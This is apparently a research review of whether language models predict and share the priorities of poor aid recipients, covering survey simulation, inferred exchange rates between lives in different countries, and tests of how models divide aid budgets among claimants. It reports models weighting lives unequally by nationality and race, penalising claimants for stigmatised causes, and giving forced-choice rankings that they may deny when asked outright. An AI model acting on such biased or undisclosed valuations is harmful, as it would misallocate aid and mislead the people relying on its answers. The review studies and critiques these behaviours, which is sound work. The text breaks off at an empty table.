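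The error about income matters most in poor countries. Life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but all four models predicted nearly the same slope for both groups. They therefore understated the value of income in the poorer countries and overstated it in the richer ones. Their predictions hardly reflect the idea that money does more good where people have less of it, which is a large part of the case for sending money abroad.

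People's priorities can differ from what predicts their life satisfaction, though. IDinsight's respondents in Ghana and Kenya often preferred saving lives to receiving cash, even though those with more money were more satisfied. The estimates also don't establish causes, since people who lose their jobs may already have been less satisfied. A model could therefore get these weights wrong and still predict which problem people would name first.

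Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models' weights reflect what people write about more than how people's lives go. For instance, writers often present education as the route to a good life, even though surveys find it has little effect once income and health are accounted for. To test how models generalize, the researchers gave them fake research papers claiming that hearing unicorn voices makes people more satisfied and that having a dinosaur companion makes them less satisfied. They then asked the models to predict the satisfaction of people with habits in between, such as keeping a pet dragon. For three of the models, predicted satisfaction fell smoothly as the habit got closer in meaning to having a dinosaur companion.

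The researchers conclude that models follow similarities in language without really understanding the concepts. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because a person who believed the papers might also expect a dragon to be much like a dinosaur.

In another experiment, they told Claude that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than in most other regions. Claude had previously rated people in the four African countries as about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so. With this information, it rated them lower, and its errors there shrank substantially, although a gap remained. Some of the original error therefore came from a fact that Claude either didn't know or didn't use. Adding the information also changed its predictions for countries outside Africa, so correcting one region this way can affect others.

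### Predicting the answers of whole groups

Knowing what share of a group would give each answer is usually more useful to a donor than knowing what one person would say. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict these shares. It combines 20 datasets, ranging from opinion surveys to gambles and moral dilemmas. The models read a description of a group and estimate what percentage of it would choose each option.

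The score compares the model's error with that of a blind guess that divides the group evenly among the options. Suppose that 50% of a group often go without a cash income, 30% sometimes do, 15% rarely do and 5% never do. If a model estimates 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, it has put 10 people in every 100 under the wrong answer. An even guess of 25% each would misplace 30. The score is 100 × (1 - 10/30), or 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores 0 and anything worse is negative. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even guess's average error over the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

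The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 and misplaced an average of about 19 people in every 100. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the even guess.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably do better, since larger models did better within most model families. But recent progress in mathematics may not carry over to this task. Among eight models, scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning but only at 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference.

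Hu and colleagues list Afrobarometer's 2021–2023 round among the datasets, out of 20, where models did best. But the score only measures how far a model improves on guessing that people split evenly across the answer options. That guess is probably easy to beat on Afrobarometer, because its options include "refused" and "don't know", which few people usually choose. In a regression that controls for which model is answering and how much people disagree, raw errors were larger on Afrobarometer than on 17 of the other 19 datasets. The models misplaced about 11 more people in every 100 than they did on a survey of Americans.

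People often disagree about priorities, which makes them particularly hard for models to predict. Even health, the problem Africans named most often in Afrobarometer's latest round, was a priority for only 38% of them. Hu and colleagues compared models before and after training on instructions and human feedback. On average, this training raised scores by about 5 points, partly because it made models better at following the prompt. The gain reached 40 points where nearly everyone gives the same answer, but it shrank as opinions became more divided, and on the most divisive questions the training made predictions worse. The trained models put too much weight on a single answer.

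Models also did worse when the prompt named a specific group. Scores fell by an average of 4.5 points for groups defined by income or social standing, compared with 1.2 for gender and 9.9 for religious practice. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on a typical question. But a donor needs a separate prediction for the poor only on questions that rich and poor people answer differently.

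### Errors within the United States and Chile

*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at differences within one country. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5, the profiles of 978 people from a nationally representative US survey. They then had the models answer 20 questions as those people, including one about how worried they were about global warming.

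The models' answers varied 27.9% less than the real ones. As with life satisfaction, some of this is expected because people with identical profiles can still disagree. Errors that differ between groups are harder to excuse. On a 100-point scale, the models overestimated Black respondents' concern by 3 points relative to White respondents'. Their overestimates also grew by 1.5 points with each step up in income. A government that relied on the models would therefore get a slightly distorted picture of how concern about the climate differs between richer and poorer people.

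The models made larger errors when the researchers combined characteristics. Black women in the survey were slightly less concerned than Black men, but the models predicted the opposite, apparently because they applied a pattern that holds for White and Hispanic Americans. Among very conservative Black respondents, the models underestimated men's concern by 19 points and overestimated women's by 5. The sample had only 105 Black respondents, so the last two figures must be based on very few people.

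The survey covered the general public and only one problem, which respondents did not rank against others. A model could correctly predict how much Americans worry about the climate and still fail to predict whether they worry more about rent.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reports much better results in Chile, but its best scores are misleading. The study used a 2024 face-to-face survey of 1,482 people. Three models correctly predicted whether people trusted political parties 94% of the time. But 94% of respondents said they did not trust parties, so a program that predicted that answer for everyone would have scored the same. The study's other measures of accuracy on this question also match what such a program would get. The models' predictions may reflect Chileans' general distrust of parties, but they are no evidence that the models could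 distinguish the people who trust parties from those who don't.

Thirteen models were right only 44% to 55% of the time when predicting how good or bad people would say the country's economic situation is, a question with more disagreement. Adding a person's political views to their demographics made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

González-Bustamante and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between men and women or between urban and rural areas, and slightly better predictions for people aged 45 to 59. They didn't compare accuracy by education or socioeconomic level, though the profiles included both, so the study doesn't show whether models predict poor Chileans' answers as well as rich Chileans'.

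### Food and aid in Kenya

The test closest to the concerns of aid recipients comes from GeoPoll, a company that sells surveys of real people and would lose business if models could replace them. For *What do Bots Eat for Breakfast?* (2024), Lau, Becker and Kibuacha interviewed 1,012 Kenyan adults by phone and had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, each answer as the same people, once in English and once in Swahili. One question was who provides aid most effectively, and people could choose more than one answer.

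| Aid provider | Chosen by Kenyans | Chosen by models (four sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities | 84% | 59–86% |
| International NGOs | 18% | 50–95% |
| Local NGOs | 9% | 48–99% |
| UN agencies | 7% | 69–98% |

The models were far more favourable to charities and the UN than Kenyans were, possibly because these organisations publish a lot about their own work, while village officials publish very little. Only 8% of the Kenyans had received humanitarian aid in the previous two years, so their answers are mostly the views of the general public.

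The models also did badly on hunger. Kenyans with less education were more likely to have gone without food. Lau and colleagues looked for this pattern in three questions about hunger in each of the four sets, and found it in only 4 of the 12 cases. In one set, the share of people who had repeatedly run out of food in the past month was 96% both for those who hadn't finished primary school and for those who had finished secondary school. Those answers would give an agency almost no help in finding the hungriest households.

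Besides GeoPoll's commercial interest, its low response rate is a reason for caution. Only 2.7% of the people it tried to reach took part, so its own figures may not describe Kenyans well. Some of the models' answers are also odd enough to suggest a technical fault. At breakfast, lunch and supper, almost none of the simulated Kenyans ate cereals, although maize is Kenya's staple food. The study is better evidence that small models can fail badly than that all models must fail.

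The American, Chilean and Kenyan tests may all have understated the models' accuracy because they had models answer while playing a persona. Liu and colleagues found that models describe a group more accurately when they estimate percentages instead.

The three tests and the one on life satisfaction did not have models predict which problems people would name as most important. Hu and colleagues come closer by including Afrobarometer, but they give results only for the whole dataset, not for each question. The argument that models misjudge priorities in low-income countries therefore relies on related questions, such as how much income matters to people and who helps them most.

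### Knowing people's priorities and acting on them

Even perfect predictions would show only that a model can estimate a group's answers when asked to. If a charity worker asks which needs in Kenya are most urgent, the model may answer without estimating what Kenyans would say, even if it could do so quite accurately. The worker would have to ask for that estimate specifically.

A model that is given a group's priorities may also disregard them, just as the models in Hosseini and colleagues' kidney cases rated responsibility as people did but chose differently.

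Conversely, a model that is wrong about what Kenyans eat for breakfast could still put hunger first when dividing a budget.

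## How models trade one life or loss against another

A model's own description of how it trades one life or loss against another is a poor guide to its decisions. Researchers can instead have the model choose between two outcomes many times and work out how much of one it would give up for the other. The best-known results compare how models value human lives in different countries. These results are easy to misread because the inferred rates depend on how the choice is worded and which formula researchers fit to the answers.

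### From choices to a rate

Researchers infer how much a model values different outcomes from how consistently it picks one over another. They conclude that it values one outcome much more if it nearly always picks that one, and that it values the two about equally if it picks each about half the time. The usual formula treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then Φ((μx - μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

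Suppose a hypothetical model chooses between saving people in country A and people in country B, and the square root in the formula equals 1.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Picks option 1 | Gap in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people saved in B | 10 people saved in A | 84% | 1 |
| 100 people saved in A | 10 people saved in A | 98% | 2 |

In the example, saving ten people in B is worth one unit more than saving ten in A. Converting that unit into lives requires knowing how much value extra lives add. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a curve on which value rises with the logarithm of the number of people, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Here, a tenfold increase in A adds two units, so multiplying the number by the square root of ten, about 3.2, adds one. Saving 32 people in A is therefore worth about as much as saving ten in B, a trade-off rate of 3.2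 lives in A for one in B.

The rate depends on the second row as much as the first. If the model had picked 100 people over 10 only 84% of the time, a tenfold increase would add one unit and the rate would be ten to one, even if the model's choices between the two countries stayed the same. A high rate can therefore mean that a model's choices depend heavily on which country people live in, or that they depend little on how many people there are. People can be insensitive to quantity too, as IDinsight found when it asked what they would pay for vaccines.

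### Choosing between two whole lives

A model's rates are easier to interpret when people have faced the same choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers prompted the model to answer as a person would.

The researchers started from 28 stories, each a few paragraphs about someone's work, family, hobbies and death. They then varied five attributes at random.

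| Attribute | How it varied |
|---|---|
| Age at death | 60 to 90 |
| Household income | From two-thirds to four-thirds of a baseline for the person's occupation |
| Year of death | 2000 to 2019, which also changed the year of birth |
| Hardship at work | In a quarter of pairs, one story mentioned stress, irregular hours or setbacks |
| Good health | In a quarter of pairs, one story mentioned good health before any final illness |

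The reference group is the general public. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers recruited them online and weighted the sample to resemble American adults in age, gender, race, education and income. GPT-5.4 made its choices before the researchers had published any results, so it can't simply have repeated those results from its training text.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (0.33) and about 68% of the time when it reasoned first (0.36). GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicts a random American's choice better than another American's choice does.

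A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it understands them no better than they understand each other. Suppose that 80 people in 100 prefer a long life on a modest income to a shorter, richer one. Two people drawn at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always chooses the longer life, as the majority does, will agree with 80% of people and be wrong about the other 20%.

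People are also inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people behaved as if they were answering at random 30% of the time. Without this noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in each pair, as in the example. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's choice in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and in 92% when it reasoned. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true rates could be much lower.

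A model that is close to the average can help show what most people would choose, but it is less useful for finding out what affected people would choose if they are a minority with different views. The researchers told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and also tried adding the respondent's attitudes to things like work, risk and money. Neither made its choices or trade-off rates noticeably closer to people's. These descriptions didn't include income or health, so the model might still do better if it were told that someone was poor or ill.

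### Income, longevity and hardship at work

To find out how much income people and the model would give up for a longer life, the researchers divided the weight each put on longevity by the weight each put on income. They did the same for hardship at work. Random answers shrink both weights by the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio. For good health and year of birth, people's answers were too noisy to give a useful comparison.

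The table shows roughly how GPT-5.4's rates differed from people's, as calculated from the published weights.

| Weight relative to income | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 45% higher | 130% higher |
| Hardship at work | 30% lower | 75% higher |

Only the 130% difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The immediate answers are therefore consistent with people's preferences, as Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the preferences are the same. If the model does overvalue longevity by 45%, an agency that used the model's rate to choose between clinics and cash grants would spend too much on clinics.

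Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions of which life people would choose but worsened its estimates of how much of one good they would give up for another. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, whereas weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition.

The model matched people better on everything else in the stories, such as family, friendships and career. The researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 stories was worth apart from the five attributes. The differences between stories in the model's immediate valuations matched those in people's valuations almost one for one, and the two sets of valuations correlated at about 0.9.

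The order of the stories also affected choices. People were slightly more likely to choose the story they saw first. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it favoured the second story, and this effect was about five times as large as the one in people. The researchers randomized the order and controlled for it, so it shouldn't distort the rates much. But if someone asks the model only once, the order could decide the answer.

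### From Americans to people in poor countries

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models might reveal the preferences of people who are hard to survey, including communities without internet access. Their results give little support for this. People without internet access write very little of the text that models learn from, and in the life-satisfaction study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, two of the four models were least accurate in Ethiopia.

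The stories also cover too narrow a range. Everyone in them lives to at least 60 and has an income based on a typical American household's. IDinsight's respondents in Ghana and Kenya lived on an average of $329 a year, and the survey asked them about children who might die before age five. A rate estimated for Americans can't simply be scaled down to fit these respondents, since a few hundred dollars can double a poor person's consumption.

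A model that perfectly predicts what people want for themselves might still not predict what they want for their community. IDinsight's respondents favoured young children far more strongly when they chose for their community than when they said what they would pay. Participants in the American study answered questions only about their own lives.

### How GPT-4o weighed deaths in different countries

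*Utility Engineering*, a paper led by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, showed models two "observations about the state of the world" at a time and asked for the letter of the one they preferred. The main experiment drew these options from 500 outcomes, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or receiving a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers for each pair they tested, ten with the options in each order.

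OpenAI's GPT-4o made largely consistent choices. Values fitted to some of its choices correctly predicted 92% of the others, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent.

The researchers then used the logarithmic curve to compare lives in 11 countries. GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria most, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium (2025), a blogger who later extended the experiment, reads the same chart as showing that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones.

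The study has no reference group, because nobody asked Nigerians, Americans or anyone else to make the same choices. Mazeika and colleagues call the rates morally concerning because they weight lives unequally. Most people would probably agree in principle that lives should count equally, but agreeing with that moral standard doesn't show what they would choose.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each model which of two observations it would prefer to be true, not which group it would let die, so it is also misleading to describe the result as a willingness to trade lives. They acknowledge that each model is free to assume its own starting point. A model might assume that Americans with a serious illness usually get treatment and Nigerians often don't. It could then regard a Nigerian's survival as better news because that survival is less expected, even if it valued the two lives equally.

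This explanation is hard to rule out unless the questions state what happens to both groups under each option. Even if it is correct, a model that confuses surprising news with valuable outcomes could still give bad advice. But the remedy would be to state the consequences clearly rather than to change how the model values people.

### Wording, order and the right to answer "equal"

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's values depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put the questions after long stretches of software code. The values correlated strongly across all these versions.

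High correlations across a wide range of outcomes don't show that a model trades one life against another at a stable rate, though. If a list runs from winning money to nuclear war, the extremes will keep the correlation high even when similar outcomes change places. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues found this pattern in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) when they changed the task in which a choice appeared. They had five models compare 50 outcomes, either in response to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions.

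The five tasks produced very similar overall rankings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their values was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. When Trhlik and colleagues compared lives with $1 million or $100 million, the ratio still varied by a factor of 1.89.

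These factors overstate the effect somewhat, because noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. They also compare values on the fitted scale, not numbers of lives. If value rises with the logarithm of the amount, doubling a ratio of values doesn't double the number of lives or dollars. The size of the shift is therefore uncertain, but the significant changes in rank are good evidence that context matters.

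The task affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than the other four models. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. When it answered the bare question, it didn't do so for any region. But it ranked the human-life outcomes against each other in nearly the same order in every task, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two tasks. For Qwen3, a Chinese model, that correlation fell as low as 0.42. So at least one recent model ranks lives in different regions in a fairly stable order, even though how those lives rank against other outcomes changes with the task.

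The bare question used in *Utility Engineering* gave results that differed more from the others than those of any task except the Reddit one. This makes the rates harder to apply to real use, where a model usually has a task and some background information.

The order of the options matters less, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of the outcome listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o's choices between money and a car fit this interpretation well. It consistently chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but always answered "A" when the sum was $3,000. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which the formula treats as equal value.

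*Utility Engineering* made models choose "A" or "B", so they couldn't answer that two options were equal or refuse to rank people by nationality. A 50–50 split between the two answers isn't quite the same as being allowed to call the options equal. The researchers say GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people if asked outright, and they take this as a sign of hidden values. But a person who believes that all lives are equal might also favour the poorer country to break the tie if forced to choose.

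Tie-breaking alone can't explain a rate of ten to one, because the options are no longer tied once one saves many more people. It could explain part of the rate if the model also gives too little weight to the number of people saved. Letting the model answer "equal" would help separate these explanations.

A ranking that appears only under forced choice could still affect people. If an agency had a model score thousands of grant applications one at a time, a small preference between nationalities could decide which applications received money, even though the agency never explicitly asked the model to compare nationalities. Researchers would need separate tests to find out whether such preferences appear in advice to donors.

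### Newer models and other groups

In late 2025, Arctotherium applied the same method to models newer than GPT-4o and to groups defined by race, sex and occupation. Most models valued the lives of white people, men and US immigration officers less than those of other groups. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, treated the groups about equally. Arctotherium later extended the test to Israelis and Palestinians.

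These results show that unequal rates aren't limited to GPT-4o. But the replication used the original study's method and shares its weaknesses, so it doesn't show that the rates measure what a model would do with lives at stake. Grok's results suggest that unequal rates aren't inevitable in a language model, although the experiment doesn't show what caused the difference.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It compares countries in pairs by which one a model would rather see gain influence and which one it trusts more to be a force for good. These rankings can't confirm or refute the earlier results about lives, because a model could distrust a government and still value the lives of the people under it.

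### Trolley problems in over 100 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared how 19 models and people responded to dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The groups differed in species, gender, fitness, social status, age or number. The researchers gave the models these dilemmas in more than 100 languages. The human answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that had collected about 40 million judgments from more than 200 countries and territories. To estimate what speakers of each language prefer, the researchers combined countries' results according to where the speakers live.

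In an earlier version of the study, the models agreed more closely with speakers of English, Korean, Hungarian and Chinese than with speakers of Hindi and Somali. Translating a question into someone's language therefore doesn't ensure that a model will answer as speakers of that language would.

The human data have limits too. Visitors to the Moral Machine were volunteers with internet access, so the data probably underrepresent the Somali speakers who matter most to the study. The visitors were also members of the general public, and a model that matched their preferences wouldn't necessarily treat affected people well. On average, they preferred to spare executives over homeless people, so a homelessness service would have good reason not to want a model that agreed with them.

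### Valuing people's lives and sharing their priorities

A model can value a group's lives highly without sharing that group's priorities. If GPT-4o really did value one Nigerian life as much as 20 American lives, that would affect how it divided money between Nigeria and the United States, but it wouldn't show whether the model would spend Nigeria's share on clinics, jobs, roads or water.

If the model applied the same extra weight to every benefit a Nigerian receives, its ranking of programmes within Nigeria wouldn't change. If it applied the weight only to deaths, it would favour health programmes over programmes that raise incomes. Nigerians would disagree about whether to welcome that, just as IDinsight's respondents in Ghana and Kenya disagreed about whether any amount of cash could justify giving up the chance to save a child.

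Conversely, a model could value all lives equally, or even favour Americans, and still rank Nigeria's problems exactly as Nigerians do. That model would serve an agency that works only in Nigeria better than a model that valued Nigerian lives highly but misjudged what Nigerians need.

Researchers could test whether a model shares recipients' priorities by giving it the choices IDinsight gave people in Ghana and Kenya and comparing the rates. But the survey's results have been public since 2019, so a model might repeat them from its training text. A better test would follow the design of the life-story study, use new choices, and keep recipients' answers unpublished until the model had answered.

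## How models divide money among needs and claimants

Official aid from rich countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounts for three-quarters of the decline. Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8%, and direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa by 26.3%. These figures are preliminary, and final ones are due in December 2026. The OECD projects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026.

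Agencies have more reason to look for a quick way to decide who goes without when they have less money to hand out. Researchers have tested how models would decide by giving them invented budgets and claimants and recording how they divide the money.

### A national budget in twelve parts

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among twelve areas, including pensions, justice and the environment. Each model divided each budget six times. The researchers compared the results with approximate shares of real European social spending, based on OECD and Eurostat statistics.

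| Area | Average of the four models | Real spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 40–45% |
| Health | 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 1–3% |
| Family and children | 5.9% | 8–10% |

For Germany, the models gave slightly smaller shares to pensions (14.1%) and housing (8.2%) than those in the table. This allocation would cut pension spending by almost two-thirds and roughly quadruple housing spending.

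Part of the gap arises because the models had to fund education, justice, the environment and migration from the same budget, while the real spending shares don't include those areas. The five areas in the table make up about 60% of the models' budgets but about 87% of real spending. Of the money for those five areas, the models gave 26% to pensions, while real governments gave 49%. Measured this way, the gaps for health and family almost disappear, but the gaps for housing and employment grow.

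Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, where housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. The models may simply have responded to the problems listed in the prompt, which included Spain's housing crisis, its youth unemployment of about 28%, and housing shortages in German cities. But the list also included the ageing of both populations, and the models still gave pensions a small share. Repeating the test without the list would show how much it affects the results.

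Governments also can't divide their budgets as if they had no existing commitments. Much of their pension spending goes to people who paid contributions for decades and planned their lives around the pensions they were promised.

The models' allocations differed most visibly on pensions. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6%, DeepSeek 16.4% and GPT-4o 7.9%. Across all issues, DeepSeek's allocations correlated at 0.99 with Claude's in Spain and 0.97 in Germany, while GPT-4o's correlated at only 0.80 with Claude's in Spain. The researchers had expected DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, to stand out from the American ones on issues such as gender equality, and it did give gender equality a smaller share.

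GPT-4o and DeepSeek each divided the budgets for Spain and Germany almost identically, despite the different problems in the prompts. Claude adapted most, putting pensions ahead of health in Spain (25.6% versus 22.4%) and health ahead of pensions in Germany (25.7% versus 19.7%).

Some differences are hard to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% over six identical requests, a gap of about $66 billion. The study's significance tests don't help much, because they seem to count the sub-categories within each area as independent observations. One test statistic is 555, but the maximum for two groups of six runs is 36. The pension result doesn't depend on these tests, since Claude's six answers for Spain all fell between 24% and 26% and DeepSeek's between 12% and 20%.

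Real government spending doesn't necessarily reflect what residents want. Nobody in the study asked Spaniards or Germans how they would divide the money, so we can't tell whether a model that gives housing four times its real share is closer to residents' wishes than their government is.

Polls about a country's biggest problem don't show how people would divide a budget. Someone who names housing first may want more spent on it without wanting pensions cut, and may leave pensions off the list because they already get so much money. In a fair test, residents would divide the same budget among the same twelve areas as the models, and the answers of pensioners, tenants and unemployed people would be reported separately.

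### Claimants who differ only by name

A model dividing money among people might also favour some claimants because of who they are. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this with requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, using 1.3 million real campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe as a guide, then combined each appeal with names that Americans associate with men or women of four racial groups to produce 600 requests.

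Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then did three tasks.

| Task | What the model does | Effect of the claimant's race |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Scores one request from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants score 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than White claimants |
| Rank | Puts several requests in order of priority | Asian claimants rank 0.07 places lower than White claimants, with no clear difference for Black or Hispanic claimants |
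| Allocate | Divides $10,000 among several requests | Depends on how obvious the comparison is |

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task. The same model would slightly favour Asian applicants if a charity had it score applications one at a time, but slightly disfavour them if it ranked the applications side by side. Lukk thinks such differences in design explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model.

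Lukk presented the allocation requests in two ways. In "transparent" bundles, the claimants told the same story and only their names differed. The median model gave everyone the same amount every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the bundles that varied race.

In "disguised" bundles, each claimant also had a different story. Lukk rotated the names among the stories so that no group got the more moving ones more often. The median model split the money equally in only 2% of the disguised bundles that varied race. The average gap between White claimants and other groups was $121, compared with $36 in the transparent bundles. The gap between men and women was $102, compared with $25.

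A gap of $121 is about 5% of the $2,500 each of four claimants would get in an equal split. This figure probably overstates the bias, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group gained. Even an unbiased model would show some gap by chance, and chance has more effect in disguised bundles, where the amounts vary more. The real difference in bias between the two kinds of bundle is therefore likely to be smaller than the measured $85 ($121 minus $36).

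Lukk suggests that a model may treat people equally only when the comparison is obvious because it recognizes a test, or because it learned how to respond from similar tests in its training text. Equal treatment may also be the right answer when claimants differ only by name, but then it should be right in the disguised bundles too. Real applicants don't send identical letters, so results from the disguised bundles are a better guide to what a charity would see.

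### Blame

Lukk wrote five versions of each appeal, varying the explanation for the same need. In all five versions of one story, the claimant has lost the use of a car and most of their shifts at work, and is two months behind on rent. One version doesn't explain how this happened. In the others, the claimant had an accident, put off repairs until the car broke down, crashed after drinking, or crashed after drinking and has since started counselling.

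The models rarely split the money equally among these claimants, even when only the reason differed. The median model did so in 3% of bundles.

| Who gets more | Than whom | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants whose need has an outside cause | Claimants whose own choice caused it | $469 |
| Claimants whose own choice caused it | Claimants with a stigmatized cause, such as drinking | $691 |
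| Claimants with a stigmatized cause who are trying to change | Claimants with the same cause who aren't | $795 |

Together, the first two differences mean that someone whose need has an outside cause gets $1,160 more than someone whose need comes from drinking or something similar. That is more than half of the $2,000 each of five claimants would get from an equal split. The $795 difference depends heavily on Grok 4.20, which gave $3,508 more to claimants who were trying to change. The other 13 models gave them about $590 more on average.

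This looks like the opposite of Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce's kidney cases, where models answering as simulated participants mostly chose at random. A kidney can't be shared, so choosing at random was the only way to treat the two patients equally. Lukk's models could have treated claimants equally by giving each $2,000, but they hardly ever did.

Lukk concludes that blame affects the amounts several times as much as race does, and by some comparisons about ten times as much. The rankings support this, since blame typically moved a claimant by a whole place or more, and race by less than a tenth of a place.

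But these large effects of blame come from bundles where only the reason differed between claimants. Lukk also reports results for disguised bundles, based on a subset of the appeals. In those bundles, the median model gave only $165 more for an outside cause than for a claimant's own choice, and $100 more to those trying to change. Those amounts are close to the racial gap of $121. Blame probably still matters more than race, since chance inflates the racial gap and doesn't inflate these figures in the same way. But the difference between the two may be much smaller when every applicant has a different story.

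The wording of the instructions strongly affects how models divide the money. Lukk's basic prompt was to divide it "based on funding priority", and two variants added a criterion.

| Criterion in the prompt | Extra for an outside cause | Extra for trying to change |
|---|---|---|
| Funding priority only | $165 | $100 |
| Need ("who would benefit most from receiving the funds") | $280 | $433 |
| Merit ("who is most deserving of support") | $381 | $467 |

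Models pay more attention to blame when the prompt mentions who is deserving, which is unsurprising. The effect of the need wording is harder to explain, because the claimants in a story have the same need whatever caused it. A model might expect someone who is still drinking to fall behind on rent again soon, so the money would do less lasting good. Patience, the Ghanaian respondent who expected families to spend cash on alcohol, reasoned similarly. But this doesn't explain why someone who put off a car repair would benefit less from the rent money than someone who had an accident.

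An agency that asks a model to fund whoever would benefit most may therefore penalize people for their past without meaning to. Telling the model to ignore why people are in need might prevent this, but Lukk didn't test that instruction.

### Whose idea of deservingness

Lukk scores each model on "deservingness alignment", or how closely its allocations follow human judgments about who deserves help. The standard comes from surveys in several countries, which found that Western publics judge welfare claimants by five criteria: how much control claimants had over their situation, whether they seem grateful, whether they have contributed to society, whether they belong to the same group as the person judging, and how great their need is. The score covers only control. Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.33) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1.30) scored highest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.46) scored lowest.

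The score is the average size of the gaps between more and less blameworthy claimants, measured in standard deviations, so a higher score means a harsher model, not necessarily a closer match with the public. If the public would penalize drinkers by $300, a model that penalizes them by $1,000 will score higher than one that matches the public exactly. The scores show that models lean in the same direction as Western publics, but they can't show whether models are harsher, because Lukk didn't have any people divide money among the same claimants.

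The score also compares models with the general public, not with people who need help. Someone who lost a job through drinking might well object to getting $1,160 less than a neighbour with the same rent debt. In that case, a high score would mean that the model matches the public in imposing a penalty that claimants reject. Lukk warns against treating the score as a measure of justice and worries that models punish people for stigmatized needs.

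Claimants wouldn't necessarily be more lenient, though. People who have stopped drinking or never drank may resent sharing a small fund with someone who hasn't tried to stop. To find out, researchers would need to ask people who have sought this kind of help to divide the $10,000 themselves. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a choice model meant to learn from people's judgments about humanitarian aid, but Nowak hasn't yet trained it on real answers.

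The appeals are also in English and set in the United States. They are invented too, but tests on real case records from homelessness services avoid that limit.

### Equal outcomes or the largest total

Even when no one is to blame, there are several defensible ways to divide things. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates them with three objects and two people. The first person values the objects at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

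| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
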